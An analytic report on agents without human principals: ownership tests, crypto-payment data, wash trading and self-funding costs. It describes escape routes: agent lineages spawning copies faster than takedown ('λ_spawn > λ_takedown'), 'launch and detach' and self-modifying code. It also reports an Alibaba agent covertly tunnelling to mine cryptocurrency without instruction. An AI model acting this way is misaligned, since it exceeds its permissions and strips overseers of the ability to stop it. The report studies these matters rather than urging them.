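# How much AI capability and wealth could be held by agents without human principals

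## What counts as an agent without a human principal, and what its share is a share of

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps, with a trained AI model choosing each step. A person types an instruction in ordinary language. The program hands it to the model, the model picks an action (open a web page, run some code, pay a bill), the program carries out the action and returns the result to the model, and the loop goes round until the task ends or the money does. Every turn of the loop needs inference, which means running the trained model to produce output. Sellers of inference charge per million tokens, a token being a piece of text about the length of a short word, or they rent out the chips by the hour. (Confusingly, the crypto industry also says "token" for a unit of value that people can trade.)

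An agent normally acts on behalf of a principal, a person or organisation that can direct it and is entitled to what it earns. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), a work of speculative design about agents that outlive their owners, describes the usual arrangement, in which the principal funds the agent, provides its computing, sets its objective and answers for the consequences.

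The money is often held in a wallet, a set of cryptographic keys that control funds on a blockchain. A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers maintain without a central operator. Whoever has the private key can sign a payment, and the ledger doesn't record whether the signer is a person or a program, so software can hold money without a bank account. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) lists a growing set of products that let agents use cryptocurrency. One is x402, a payment standard Coinbase launched in 2025 that lets a website charge an agent within a web request. The agent pays in stablecoins, which are crypto tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one US dollar.

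If every agent serves some human, then a balance of power among agents is also a balance among the humans they serve, and those humans receive whatever the agents gain. An agent without a human principal competes for the same customers, chips and capital, but its gains go to nobody. How much this matters depends on how large a share such agents hold. To interpret that share, we need to define which agents count as having no human principal and what total the share is measured against.

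### Two tests

Hansmann (2006), in *Ownership and Organizational Form*, defines a firm's owners as the people who have both the right to control it and the right to take its net earnings. His reason for keeping the two rights together is that people who control a firm but can't take its earnings have little incentive to maximise them. Software makes the rights easy to separate, since one key can govern an agent's instructions and another its money. Each right therefore needs its own test: whether any human, alone or through an organisation, can direct or stop the agent (control), and whether any human, alone or through an organisation, can claim what it earns (proceeds).

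| | Someone can claim the proceeds | No one can claim the proceeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Someone can direct or stop it** | An ordinary agent with a principal | An agent with an off switch but money no one can reach |
| **No one can direct or stop it** | An agent that still pays a human who has no say over it | An agent outside human hands altogether |

A strict count of ownerless agents includes only the bottom right cell, where both answers are no. A broad count includes the whole bottom row, which covers every agent that no one can direct or stop, whether or not it still pays someone. Neither count includes agents in the top right cell. No one collects from them, but a person who can switch an agent off is in a good position to set terms for its money as well.

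Much depends on what "can" means. Hansmann has formal rights in mind, so he counts the scattered shareholders of a large company as its owners even if they make little use of their votes. Likewise, an owner who hasn't looked at an agent for a year still controls it if the keys still work. But a formal right counts for little here if nobody can enforce it. Hu and Fangting imagine a family who have the will and the court order for a dead man's agent "and no address to serve them to". The heirs own the agent on paper, but nobody can direct it or collect from it, so it is ownerless. More specifically, it is an orphaned agent, one that had a principal and lost it.

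"Stop" needs a limit too, or no agent would qualify. A government can cut the power to a data centre, and Marino and Juels note that stablecoin issuers can freeze or confiscate the coins they issue. A workable test is whether one person or organisation, acting alone, can end the agent's operation. A cloud company can if it hosts the agent's only copy, but not if it hosts one of forty. A stablecoin issuer can if the agent keeps all its money in that issuer's coin, because freezing the coins would leave the agent unable to pay its bills.

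This line is open to dispute because it excludes from both counts any self-funded agent (one that pays its running costs from its own earnings) whose only copy is on a stranger's server. Someone could fairly object that the server owner's power to remove the agent is not a power to command it. On that view, those agents belong in the count, and including them would probably raise it a good deal. Theft is an easier case, because a hacker who might drain an agent's wallet has no claim to the money in it.

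Some of the crypto literature classifies agents by a different criterion. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) counts an agent as fully autonomous once it plans and acts independently, manages its own funds and signs transactions without human approval. This criterion concerns whether a human must approve each payment, so a company could own and run ten thousand agents that meet it. Agents that fund their own operations from revenue on the blockchain are closer to this report's subject, but they fall in one of the least populated parts of the taxonomy.

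### Hard cases

An agent with its own wallet is still under human control if it runs on a server that its launcher can switch off. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey of the overlap between the two fields, list the belief that a wallet changes this among the industry's misconceptions. They distinguish "intelligence autonomy", acting on perception and learning instead of fixed rules, from "execution autonomy", resistance to tampering, censorship and shutdown. A wallet adds to neither. It doesn't make the model more intelligent, and the operator can still turn off the machine. It does automate payments, so that a person doesn't have to approve each one, but Allen and colleagues point out that software can get the same automation from ordinary centralised finance, without a blockchain.

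Often the agent doesn't hold the key. Turnkey, a signing service that *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) covers, keeps the key inside protected hardware, and the agent can only request signatures, subject to programmed rules. The same kind of hardware can also let an agent hold its own keys. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) defines a trusted execution environment as an isolated region of a processor whose memory the host's operating system cannot read. An agent can generate and seal its keys there, and Hu and Fangting explain that not even the person who deployed the agent can then extract them. Sealed keys keep the launcher from taking the money, but if the launcher can still shut the agent down, the agent sits in the top right cell.

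Truth Terminal, the best-known rich agent and by some accounts the first AI millionaire, fails both tests. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons* describes how Ayrey, a researcher, fine-tuned an open Llama model and gave it limited freedom to post on X, and how its posts prompted the creation of $GOAT, the crypto token that made its fortune. Jakobson's *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI’s Future* later reported that Ayrey had privately sold the agent's holdings in another token. Because Ayrey can sell the agent's assets, he controls them, whatever he intends for the money.

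Next, suppose nobody can redirect or stop an agent, and every week it sends a tenth of its profit to its launcher. It belongs in the broad count but not the strict one. US courts have disagreed over a similar case. Tornado Cash was a "mixer", a service that hides the trail of crypto payments, and it ran partly on smart contracts (programs stored on a blockchain that execute automatically) that no one could alter. The Treasury sanctioned it, which required something that counts as property. The district court sided with the Treasury. According to Dynamis LLP's *Decentralized Tech Triumph*, the court found that the organisation running Tornado Cash had an interest in the contracts because it profited from them.

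On 26 November 2024 the Fifth Circuit reversed that judgment in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. It held that immutable smart contracts are not property under the sanctions statute, according to Levin, McDonald and colleagues in *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer*. The court reasoned that the rights to control a thing and to exclude others from it are key to property, and that nobody could exercise either right over these contracts, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, Notice & Comment. The court didn't extend this to all smart contracts. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* stresses the difference between contracts that an operator can update or disconnect and contracts that no one can.

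In deciding ownership, the district court gave weight to proceeds and the appeals court to control. The ruling covers one statute and a stored program, and an AI agent that has to keep buying inference is much easier to stop than a stored program. But the ruling still makes the broad count useful, because a court can find that something is nobody's property even though it makes money for somebody.

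A charity's agent is the opposite case. Hansmann classes nonprofit firms as ownerless, "or, viewed differently, self-owned", because the people who control them have no right to the net earnings. "Ownerless" has a narrower meaning for agents. A nonprofit hospital's trustees can tell its agent what to do and can shut it down, so the agent has a principal, the hospital, and belongs in neither count.

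The last case is a company's agent that disobeys. Marino and Juels report that researchers at Alibaba found one of their agents had opened covert network tunnels to mine cryptocurrency without instruction. They also describe Lobstar Wilde, an agent that sent someone $450,000 worth of tokens instead of the intended tip of about $100. Such misbehaviour doesn't make an agent ownerless. So long as the company can halt the program and keep whatever it mined, the company is still the principal, just as an employer is still an employer when the staff ignore instructions. That would change if the agent copied itself to machines the company couldn't reach, because the company, like the heirs, would then have a right it had no power to enforce.

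### How far an agent can get from its launcher

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of that separation, which it divides into four successive levels. At Level 1 the agent is a capable tool. A human sponsor supplies its accounts, computing and means of payment, and stopping the process or revoking the credentials is enough to end it. At Level 2 the agent holds and spends its own funds, and its expected revenue at least covers its running costs (the break-even condition). It still runs in one place, so shutting down that machine or account disables it, however much money it has.

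At Level 3, the agent no longer depends on one machine. It rents new servers, transfers its keys, policies and memory to them, and resumes work without human help, so it persists as a lineage of copies. Qu and colleagues give the criterion as λ_spawn > λ_takedown, meaning that new copies must come online faster than other people take copies down. A lineage that starts five copies a day will last if it loses three a day but die out if it loses six, however much money it has. At Level 4, the agent also revises its own strategies, tools and code, tests the revisions and deploys them. It can then "launch and detach", which means it keeps running without any single administrative domain directing it.

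Someone can still stop the agent at Levels 1 and 2, but by definition no one can at Level 4. At Level 3, someone may or may not have that power, because the inequality measures resistance to removal, and a lineage that no host can remove may still accept orders from a launcher who kept the keys. In April 2026, Qu and colleagues acknowledged that no fully self-sovereign agent existed yet.

Who gets the money depends on which of three wallet arrangements the copies use, and reaching a level does not settle it. With independent wallets, each copy controls its own funds and keeps all its revenue, so the developer neither controls the money nor benefits from it. With a shared wallet, all the copies pay into and draw from one pool that the developer set up. With dual wallets, each copy has a private wallet for its own operation. Once that wallet's balance passes a threshold, the copy sends part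 of the surplus, as a kind of tax, to a second wallet it shares with the developer.

| Wallet arrangement | Can the developer take money? | Can the developer stop the copies? | Place at Level 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | No | No | Strict and broad counts |
| Dual | Yes, part of the surplus | No | Broad count only |
| Shared | Yes | Yes, by emptying the pool | Neither count |

The bottom row is close to a contradiction, because Level 4 excludes any single controller, and a developer who can cut off every copy's funds by withdrawing the shared pool is one. Qu and colleagues describe the pool as a central control point, though they write "hinder" where the table has "stop", and copies that had opened other wallets might survive. They expect the shared and dual arrangements to appear early because developers want to be paid. If they are right, the first agents to escape human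 direction will mostly add to the broad count, and the strict count will lag behind it.

An agent can count as having no human principal under both tests and still pursue a goal that a human chose. Qu and colleagues consider only agents that pursue goals a developer set and never rewrite those goals. A goal fixed at launch isn't direction under the control test, because nobody can change it now. The strict count would therefore include an agent that spends its earnings on spreading a dead man's political pamphlets, even though it is still doing what he wanted. Courts hold developers, deployers and operators responsible for what AI software does, but liability is also separate from control, since a developer who owes damages for an agent may be unable to turn it off.

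### Four fractions

"Ten per cent of the economy" could mean several things, and the fractions below can differ by factors of thousands for the same agents.

| Share | Numerator | Denominator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents | Ownerless agents running on a given day | All AI agents running on that day |
| Compute | Chip-hours that ownerless agents use in a period, on rented or owned chips | All chip-hours that AI systems use in that period |
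| Capital | Value, net of debts, of what ownerless agents own on a given date | All net wealth on that date, whoever holds it |
| Transactions | Value of the payments that ownerless agents make in a period | Value of all payments in that period |

Each fraction has a strict and a broad version. Each can also use a narrower denominator, such as payments by AI agents only, but the result needs its own label, because agents without human principals could make a large share of AI agent payments and still make a negligible share of all payments.

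The share of agents is the easiest share to picture but the hardest to measure. A Level 3 lineage with a thousand copies could be counted as one agent or a thousand. It is also unclear when an agent has died. Hu and Fangting observe that an agent on a blockchain only freezes when it runs out of money, and anyone can revive it decades later by adding money to its wallet. If two people count only the copies running on a given day, they at least have a chance of reaching the same figure.

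Suppose an economy has 1,000 running agents, 100,000 chip-hours of AI computing a day, $1 billion of wealth and $10 million of payments a day. One agent is ownerless in the strict sense. It rents eight chips around the clock, has $20,000 in stablecoins, and trades by sending out the whole sum and getting it back fifty times a day. It makes up 0.1% of agents. It uses 8 × 24 = 192 chip-hours a day, which is 0.19% of compute. Its $20,000 is 0.002% of capital. Its payments total 50 × $20,000 = $1 million a day, which is 10% of transactions. Both of the last two figures are correct, even though the agent's share of transactions is 5,000 times its share of capital.

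The gap arises because capital is a stock, an amount at one moment, while transactions are a flow, an amount per day or per year. The same $20,000 counts once in the stock and fifty times in the flow. Trading volume measures how active an agent is but shows almost nothing about how much it could buy. Dividing a year of agent payments by the world's wealth therefore gives a number with no useful meaning.

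Compute is also a flow, and the agent owns none of the chips it uses. At an invented rent of $2 per chip-hour, it pays $384 a day for eight chips, and their owner can decline to renew the lease. If the agent bought the chips, its share of compute would stay at 0.19%, but the chips would become part of its capital and the former owner could no longer end the supply. Anyone forecasting that agents will "control" some percentage of compute should therefore specify whether the agents would own the chips or rent them.

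If the agent also issues its own token, keeps ten million of them, and the last one sold for 50 cents, its holding is worth $5 million on paper and its share of capital rises from 0.002% to about 0.5%. But if everyone willing to buy the token has $30,000 between them, selling the whole holding would raise at most $30,000, and probably less. Some human fortunes have the same problem. In her newsletter *Citation Needed*, White discusses the crypto entrepreneur Justin Sun, who according to Bloomberg owns more than 60 billion TRX tokens. They would be worth $21 billion at the quoted price, but they make up about 63% of all TRX in circulation, and White thinks it unlikely that he could turn them into cash. For an agent, the difference between quoted value and cash determines how long it can keep running. With no further income, the invented agent's stablecoins would pay its rent for 52 days, while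 its tokens would pay for more than 35 years if it could sell them all at the quoted price.

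## What crypto-agent market data show today

Of the four shares, the share of transactions has the best public data, because x402 payments settle on blockchains that anyone can read. The data clearly show money moving between addresses. They are much weaker evidence of whether an AI agent sent it, and they include almost nothing about whether that agent has an owner.

### How an x402 payment works

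Suppose an agent needs a weather forecast that costs one cent.

1. The agent sends an ordinary web request for the forecast.
2. The server replies with status code 402, "Payment Required", and gives the price, the coin it accepts and the address to pay. (The code has been part of the web's basic protocol since the 1990s, but hardly anyone used it.)
3. The agent uses its private key to sign an authorisation for a transfer of one cent to that address.
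4. The agent repeats the request with the signature attached.
5. A facilitator, which is a service that relays payments, checks the signature, submits the transfer to the blockchain and pays the network's fee, known as gas.
6. The server delivers the forecast.

The coin is almost always USDC, a dollar stablecoin issued by Circle. It accounted for 99.6% of the value that Hodge (2026) measured for the blockchain analytics firm TRM Labs in *Who's Actually Paying?*

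Most of these payments take place on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase incubated. For each payment, the ledger records the payer's address, the recipient's address, the amount, the time, and a marker that the USDC contract emits whenever someone uses a signed authorisation. Other services use the same kind of authorisation, so the record doesn't identify the payment as x402. The ledger also doesn't include the web request, so it doesn't show what the payer bought or whether the server delivered it.

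*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by counting a transfer only if it carried the marker and came through one of 30 known facilitators. It found 136.7 million such payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, in the 280 days from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026. Using the marker alone would have raised the total to $772 million. Counting every USDC transfer from any address that ever relayed such a payment would have raised it to $42.3 billion, almost a thousand times the paper's figure, because those addresses also carry large transfers unrelated to x402.

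### The published counts

The most quoted count comes from Chainalysis, another analytics firm, which recorded more than 138 million x402 payments on Base by the third quarter of 2026, up from about 1,500 in mid-2025 (Grigera Naón, 2026, *AI agents are on a shopping spree*). BTC-ECHO's *USDC im Aufwind?* attributes the figure to the firm's Geography of Crypto Report 2026. The figure counts payments, not users or dollars, as the Turkish news report *Yapay zekanın kripto ödemeleri 138 milyonu aştı* notes.

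Hodge counted 198.9 million payments worth $52.7 million on Base, Solana and Polygon since May 2025. Ling and colleagues also measured Solana, using a looser rule there because its USDC transfers carry no equivalent marker. Their totals for Base and Solana add up to $53.2 million, within 1% of Hodge's figure. Hodge's period is longer, but little money moved in the extra months, so the two studies support each other on the total transferred between addresses.

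The payment counts match less closely. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, counted another 11.6 million payments on Base in the 30 days to 3 August 2026. Adding these to the 136.7 million gives 148 million, more than Chainalysis counted over a longer period. Chainalysis probably recognises fewer facilitators or leaves some payments out.

Two other dollar totals differ by a factor of almost five. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* gives an "adjusted" volume of $15.0 million since May 2025. OpenZeppelin (2026), a blockchain security company, cites a report by the crypto firm Keyrock that found $73 million between May 2025 and April 2026. Keyrock's total is well above Hodge's even though its period ends months earlier, so Keyrock must be including payments that Hodge does not. The latest weekly figure is for the week of 17 August and comes from Cryptopolitan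 (2026).

| Source | Period | Blockchains | Payments | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ling and colleagues | 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026 | Base | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
| Ling and colleagues | Same | Solana | 49.5 million | $9.0 million |
| Hodge | May 2025 to about September 2026 | Base, Solana, Polygon | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |
| Chainalysis, in Grigera Naón | May 2025 to September 2026 | Base | Over 138 million | Not given |
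| Visa | From May 2025 | All x402 | 109.6 million | $15.0 million, adjusted |
| Keyrock, in OpenZeppelin | May 2025 to April 2026 | Not given | 176 million | $73 million |
| Jin and colleagues | 30 days to 3 August 2026 | Base | 11.6 million | $0.64 million |
| Cryptopolitan | Week of 17 August 2026 | All x402 | 8.7 million | $0.37 million |

One August figure is far out of line with these. Solana Compass' *Solana claims top spot on x402* reported that agents settled $3.3 million on Solana alone in one week. The same article reports 5.1 million x402 transfers on Solana over 90 days, about 65% of them in that week. That is about 3.3 million transfers, so the $3.3 million may be a transfer count mistaken for a dollar amount.

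### Self-payments and the PING surge

An operator can produce x402 payments almost for free, because the facilitator pays the gas. Ling and colleagues estimate that reproducing all 136.7 million payments on Base would cost facilitators about $355,000 in gas (range $96,000 to $554,000). Operators also have a reason to produce them, because public rankings order services by how many payments they complete, and the promoters of several crypto tokens cite x402 activity as a selling point.

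The first surge came from one of these tokens, PING, which launched in October 2025. It was "pay-to-mint", so anyone who made an x402 payment to the issuer received newly created PING and could hope to resell it at a profit. Around 25 October, daily payments jumped by about 1.5 million. October also had 175,234 paying addresses, the most of any month in the data. Webeconomia's *Pagamenti agentici* (2026) attributes much of x402's growth to this kind of meme-coin speculation.

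A filter for wash trades, in which the same party is on both sides, wouldn't necessarily remove these payments, since a buyer of PING could be unrelated to the issuer. But the payments are poor evidence of an agent economy, because the buyers wanted a speculative token and a person with a short script could pay as easily as an agent could.

The next surge was mostly wash trading. In November, three wallets paid themselves 27.1 million times, then all stopped within two seconds of each other. Another operator, lnpay, gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each, and those wallets paid lnpay's collection address 31.6 million times. Of the $415,765 that arrived there, 98% went back to the wallet that had funded the operation, so it cost only $6,917.

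Daily payments dropped by about 684,000 on 1 January 2026, when the largest facilitator began charging a fee per payment. Ling and colleagues can't separate the effect of the fee from that of the operators' own shutdowns at about the same time. By then the monthly number of paying addresses had fallen to 14,581, while the average number of payments per address had risen from 23 in October to 832.

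Ling and colleagues sorted every payment on Base by whether the money reached anyone outside the payer's own group of wallets.

| Where the money went | Share of payments | Value | Share of value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Back to the same wallet, or round a fully closed group | 21.2% | $23.9 million | 54.1% |
| To another wallet in a linked group that is not fully closed | 63.8% | $7.4 million | 16.8% |
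| To someone outside any group they could identify | 15.0% | $12.8 million | 29.1% |

The middle row is ambiguous because a company that holds wallets for many customers would also pay from one of its own addresses to another, and real customers could be behind those payments. Trade between independent parties on Base could be as high as $20.3 million, but only $187,861 demonstrably went from outside payers to services in Coinbase's catalogue for x402 sellers.

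The catalogue lists far more offers than there are active sellers. Its 25,163 offers on Base led to only 811 distinct payment addresses. Of those, 624 had ever received an x402 payment, and their median lifetime earnings were $3.96. Only 97 had earned $100 or more. An agent that tried to support itself through x402 sales would be entering a market where most sellers have earned very little.

According to Chainalysis, more than 87% of payments were for ten cents or less, and yet most of the money moves in larger amounts. A rough calculation shows how both can be true. Apply the 87% to the 136.7 million payments in Ling and colleagues' data. That makes 118.9 million small payments, which can't add up to more than $11.9 million even if every one of them was for a full ten cents. The remaining 17.8 million payments must then account for at least $32.2 million of the $44.1 million, an average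 of about $1.80 each. So a typical payment is a few cents, while at least 73% of the value is in the minority of payments above ten cents. (The two datasets cover slightly different periods, but the gap is too wide for that to matter.)

Wash trading also explains a disagreement over monthly volume. One widely repeated figure was $24 million a month. In March 2026, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) put it at about $3 million, or $1.6 million without wash trades. Ling and colleagues' data support the lower figures. Their total for Base averages $4.7 million a month, and removing wash trades leaves between $1.4 million and $2.2 million, depending on how one treats the middle row of the table.

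iProUP's *Agentes de IA empiezan a mover millones con criptomonedas* (2026), published in October, still gives the old figure of $24 million as the volume for July 2026, with 75 million payments. Jin and colleagues found $639,049 on Base in a 30-day window that covers nearly all of July. If the $24 million were right, July alone would account for almost half of all the money Hodge found on three blockchains since x402 began.

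### Telling agents from scripts

Even a payment between strangers may not involve an AI agent. A program that buys the same weather forecast every hour needs no AI model but leaves the same record as an agent. Some data providers avoid this problem by labelling payments by protocol. Dune's *Agentic payments* dataset of x402 and similar payments covers both "AI agents and automated services". It classes the payments as commerce between businesses, with confidence marked as high.

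Hodge tries to separate the two. He first removes addresses that pay themselves, bulk flows from only one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. This leaves $25.62 million of the $52.7 million. He then applies two tests to the payers. Under the permissive test, a payer counts as a possible agent if its average payment is under a dollar and its amounts vary. The strict test also requires that the pattern last for months and that the payer either has paid more than one seller or appears in a public agent registry. About $1.9 million (7.5%) of the $25.62 million passes the permissive test, and about $154,000 (0.6%) passes the strict one.

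Those are small sums for 16 months. Hodge puts the current volume from agents at $5,000 to $11,000 a month. On Hodge's figures, all the apparent agents on x402 together spend less than the invented agent in the previous section, which would spend $11,520 a month on rent alone for eight chips at $2 an hour each.

Hodge assumes in both tests that an agent shops around, so its payments vary, while a script pays the same price repeatedly. He acknowledges that this may miss agents with a single purpose. That is a serious weakness in a count of ownerless agents, because an agent that has to cover its own costs has good reason to buy inference only from the cheapest seller. If that seller charges a flat price, both tests will class the agent as a script.

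Ling and colleagues also measured how much each address's rate of payment swings over the day, as a fraction of its average rate, so an address with no daily rhythm scores zero. The median score was 0.79 for addresses that pay services in the catalogue and 0.08 for those in the fictitious group. The catalogue payers probably follow a daily rhythm because people set tasks for their software while they are awake. This rhythm is only weak evidence that the more genuine payers work for humans, because an ownerless agent with human customers would also be busiest when those customers were awake.

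### Who owns the payers

The ledger shows payers only as addresses, so the evidence on who owns the wallets is indirect. Grigera Naón describes the usual arrangement as an allowance: a developer puts stablecoins in a bot's wallet, and the bot spends them without approval for each payment. Chainalysis found patterns that fit this description. The median time between a wallet's first deposit and its first payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes in the third quarter of 2026, as one would expect if developers now open wallets for particular jobs. Of the wallets that were first funded in the second quarter of 2026 and made payments on at least two separate days, 89% received more money within 30 days.

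Repeat deposits suggest that someone, probably a principal, is topping up the wallet. But a self-funded agent could produce the same pattern by keeping its earnings in one wallet and moving some to another whenever it has bills to pay. To tell the two apart, an analyst would have to trace each deposit back to see whether the money originally came from a customer or a sponsor.

Ling and colleagues did some of this tracing. On Solana, a single address first funded 57% of all 227,133 paying addresses. On Base, 45% of payments belong to two operators, lnpay and t54, that advertise their collection addresses under their own web domains. Someone almost certainly controls those payers. But a wash-trade filter removes most of these payments, so the best evidence on ownership covers payments that probably aren't real commerce.

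Agent registries look like a more direct source of data. The largest follow ERC-8004 (also written EIP-8004), a standard that gives an agent an identifier on a blockchain, with a list of what it can do and feedback from those who have dealt with it. On 3 August 2026, Jin and colleagues counted 386,665 registered identities on 26 blockchains.

Many of these identities show little sign of use. BNB Smart Chain has 62% of them but only one piece of feedback for every 20 identities, while Base averages about ten pieces of feedback per identity. Jin and colleagues also sampled 746 identities that offer tools to other AI programs, a group likely to be more active than most. They found 605 distinct wallets behind these identities, so some wallets serve several "agents". Of those wallets, 445 sent at least one transaction in the first seven months of 2026.

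The owner of each identity in the registry is an address, and a separate wallet can carry out the agent's transactions. A person, a company or another program may hold the key to the owner's address. In principle, the agent could hold that key itself and be listed as its own owner. Hodge adds that statements of ownership in such registries are voluntary and unverified, and that most participants don't make them. Agents without owners also have no obligation to register. An agent's presence in the registry, or its absence, therefore doesn't establish whether it has a principal.

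### What agents hold

Data on holdings are thinner. Anyone can look up the balance of a known address, but it is hard to establish which wallets belong to agents, who can sign for them and how much of the balance could be converted into cash.

Truth Terminal shows why the first question is who holds the keys. Ayrey turned a quoted value into spendable money when he sold the agent's holdings in one token. Because he controls that money, none of it is included in the strict or the broad count.

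Agents with their own tokens are easy to overvalue. On Virtuals, a platform where people launch agents with publicly traded tokens, an agent's "market value" is the price of its token multiplied by the number of tokens, and outside buyers may hold most of them. Suppose an agent's token has a market value of $50 million, and the agent's own wallet contains 5% of the tokens and $40,000 in stablecoins. The agent has $2.54 million on paper, but it can rely only on the $40,000 to pay for inference. If its creator holds the wallet's key, even the $40,000 counts here as the creator's.

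Olas is a simpler case because it offers agents for people to own and run, so the user is the agent's principal. elizaOS is free software for building agents, and builders can arrange the keys however they like. Its developer, Eliza Labs, claims that people have built more than 50,000 agents with it, according to Nevermined's *Agentic Payments & Settlement*. That figure doesn't show how many of the agents are still running, how many have money, or how many have an owner.

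Much of the money around agents comes from people speculating on the idea, and token trading involves much larger sums than agents spend. Nevermined, which sells payment software for agents, also reports that tokens connected with x402 changed hands for more than $224 million in 24 hours. That is over four times the total value of all the x402 payments Hodge could find since the protocol began.

### An upper bound, and the filter with no data

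The payment figures at least limit how large the ownerless share of x402 spending can be. We can assume that every dollar in Hodge's total came from an ownerless agent and divide that total by all stablecoin transfers, which Webeconomia puts at about $28 trillion in 2025. That figure is secondhand but good enough for an order of magnitude. We can then apply the filters one at a time.

| Payments remaining | Value | Share of $28 trillion |
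| --- | --- | --- |
| All x402 payments | $52.7 million | 1.9 millionths |
| Without self-payments, bulk flows and sellers with few buyers | $25.62 million | 0.9 millionths |
| Without payers that don't look like agents | $154,000 to $1.9 million | 0.005 to 0.07 millionths |
| Without agents that have owners | No data | Anywhere from zero to the row above |

Hodge's total covers about 16 months and the $28 trillion covers 12. Scaled down to a year, his total is $39.5 million, or 1.4 millionths of the $28 trillion. The choice of denominator matters more, because stablecoin transfers include the same coins moving back and forth between traders many times a day. If only 1% of the $28 trillion paid for goods and services (an invented figure), Hodge's full 16-month total for x402 payments would be about 0.02% of that amount, which is a hundred times its share of all transfers but still tiny.

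Only the first row is a safe upper bound, because each filter could remove agents it is meant to keep. A self-funded agent that buys from one seller at a fixed price looks like a script, and a lineage of copies that pay each other from a shared pool looks like a wash-trading operator. The lower rows are better guesses about agents in general, but the filters could have removed payments made by an ownerless agent.

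The bound also applies only to x402. An ownerless agent could send stablecoins directly to a supplier, or make its money by trading, and neither would appear in these data. To account for 0.01% of stablecoin transfers, ownerless agents would have to move $2.8 billion a year, about 53 times Hodge's total. Eight agents like the hypothetical trader in the previous section could do this with $160,000 between them, because each would turn over its $20,000 fifty times a day and so move $365 million a year. A tiny share of x402 payments is therefore good evidence that ownerless agents buy very little through x402, but it can't rule out a larger share of trading.

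The best evidence for the last row comes from outside the payment data. Qu and colleagues acknowledged in April 2026 that no fully self-sovereign agent existed yet. If that is still true, few if any of these payments belong in the strict count. The broad count is more uncertain because a wallet that sends part of its income to a developer looks the same on the ledger whether or not the developer can still switch the agent off.

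## What it costs an agent to pay its own way

An agent that nobody sponsors lasts only as long as its money does. To keep going, it has to meet the break-even condition, which Qu and colleagues write as:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

E[R] is the agent's expected revenue over some period, such as a week, and the terms on the right are its costs over the same period.

C_inf, the cost of inference, can grow faster than the number of steps because the model usually rereads the task's history at every step. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens to the history and the seller charges $1 per million tokens (both figures are invented). Over 100 steps the model reads 1,000 + 2,000 + ... + 100,000 tokens, or 5.05 million, which costs $5.05. Over 200 steps it reads 20.1 million, so twice the steps cost about four times as much. Agents can limit this growth by summarising their history,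 and some sellers charge less for text the model has already read.

An agent could instead rent chips and run a model that anyone can download. At the invented rent of $2 per chip-hour from the first section, one chip costs $336 a week, whether or not the agent has any work. A company that sells inference can keep a chip busy with many customers' requests, so a small agent will usually spend less by buying tokens.

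C_tool covers what the agent buys from other services, such as data and web searches. C_cloud is the rent for the machine that runs the agent's program and stores its files. In *Can an AI agent pay for itself*, a Manifund funding appeal, one agent's owner estimates this rent at about $10 a day. C_tx is the cost of sending payments, which is about a quarter of a cent per x402 payment on Base, based on the gas estimate in the previous section.

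C_retry is the money the agent spends on failed attempts, which C_inf and C_tool must exclude to avoid double counting. C_retry is often by far the largest of the five terms.

Qu and colleagues mention an AI model, MiniMax M2.5, whose developer reports a running cost of about $1 an hour in some configurations, or about $168 for a week of continuous use. They also cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in one week. An agent with those earnings and that running cost would have a surplus of about $32 for the week.

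The surplus is only an illustration, because the figures come from different systems and the $200 is the blog agent's revenue before costs. Adding a $10-a-day server raises the weekly cost to $238 and turns the surplus into a $38 loss. The agent also earned only about ten cents a post, so writing and publishing each post could cost no more than that if the agent were to break even. One good week is weak evidence about the next, especially when a single platform decides what the posts earn.

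Qu and colleagues accept that self-sufficiency is currently too difficult for most agents, but they argue that an agent needs to be profitable only in a narrow line of work, or only some of the time. If an agent finds 40 hours of work a week at $2 an hour, it earns $80. If it costs $1 an hour to run, it loses $88 a week by running all the time but makes $40 by running only when it has work. It also has to look for that work. Checking for jobs every ten minutes takes 1,008 checks a week, which cost about $50 at five cents each.

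### Paying for failed attempts

The best data on how often agents fail at paid work come from the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 projects that Upwork freelancers had completed. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, each project has a written brief, the input files and the freelancer's finished work. An AI agent attempts the same project, and human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the result. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

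When the benchmark launched, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. If each attempt costs $5, that agent spends $5 / 0.025 = $200 for every project it completes, including $195 on failed attempts. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5, the best of three newer models, reached 15.8%. (The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives an earlier figure of 16.1%.) At $5 an attempt, Fable 5 would spend about $32 for every project it completes.

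But $5 is probably far too low for this kind of work. The Center for AI Safety allowed the agents to spend up to $50 on each project, or $150 for Fable 5 because its tokens cost more. It set the limits high enough that the agents wouldn't reach them on too many projects, so the last column of this table is an upper bound.

| Agent | Automation rate | Cost per success at $5 an attempt | Spending cap per attempt | Cost per success at the cap |
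| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best at launch | 2.5% | $200 | Not given | Not given |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $79 | $50 | $794 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $60 | $50 | $602 |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $32 | $150 | $949 |

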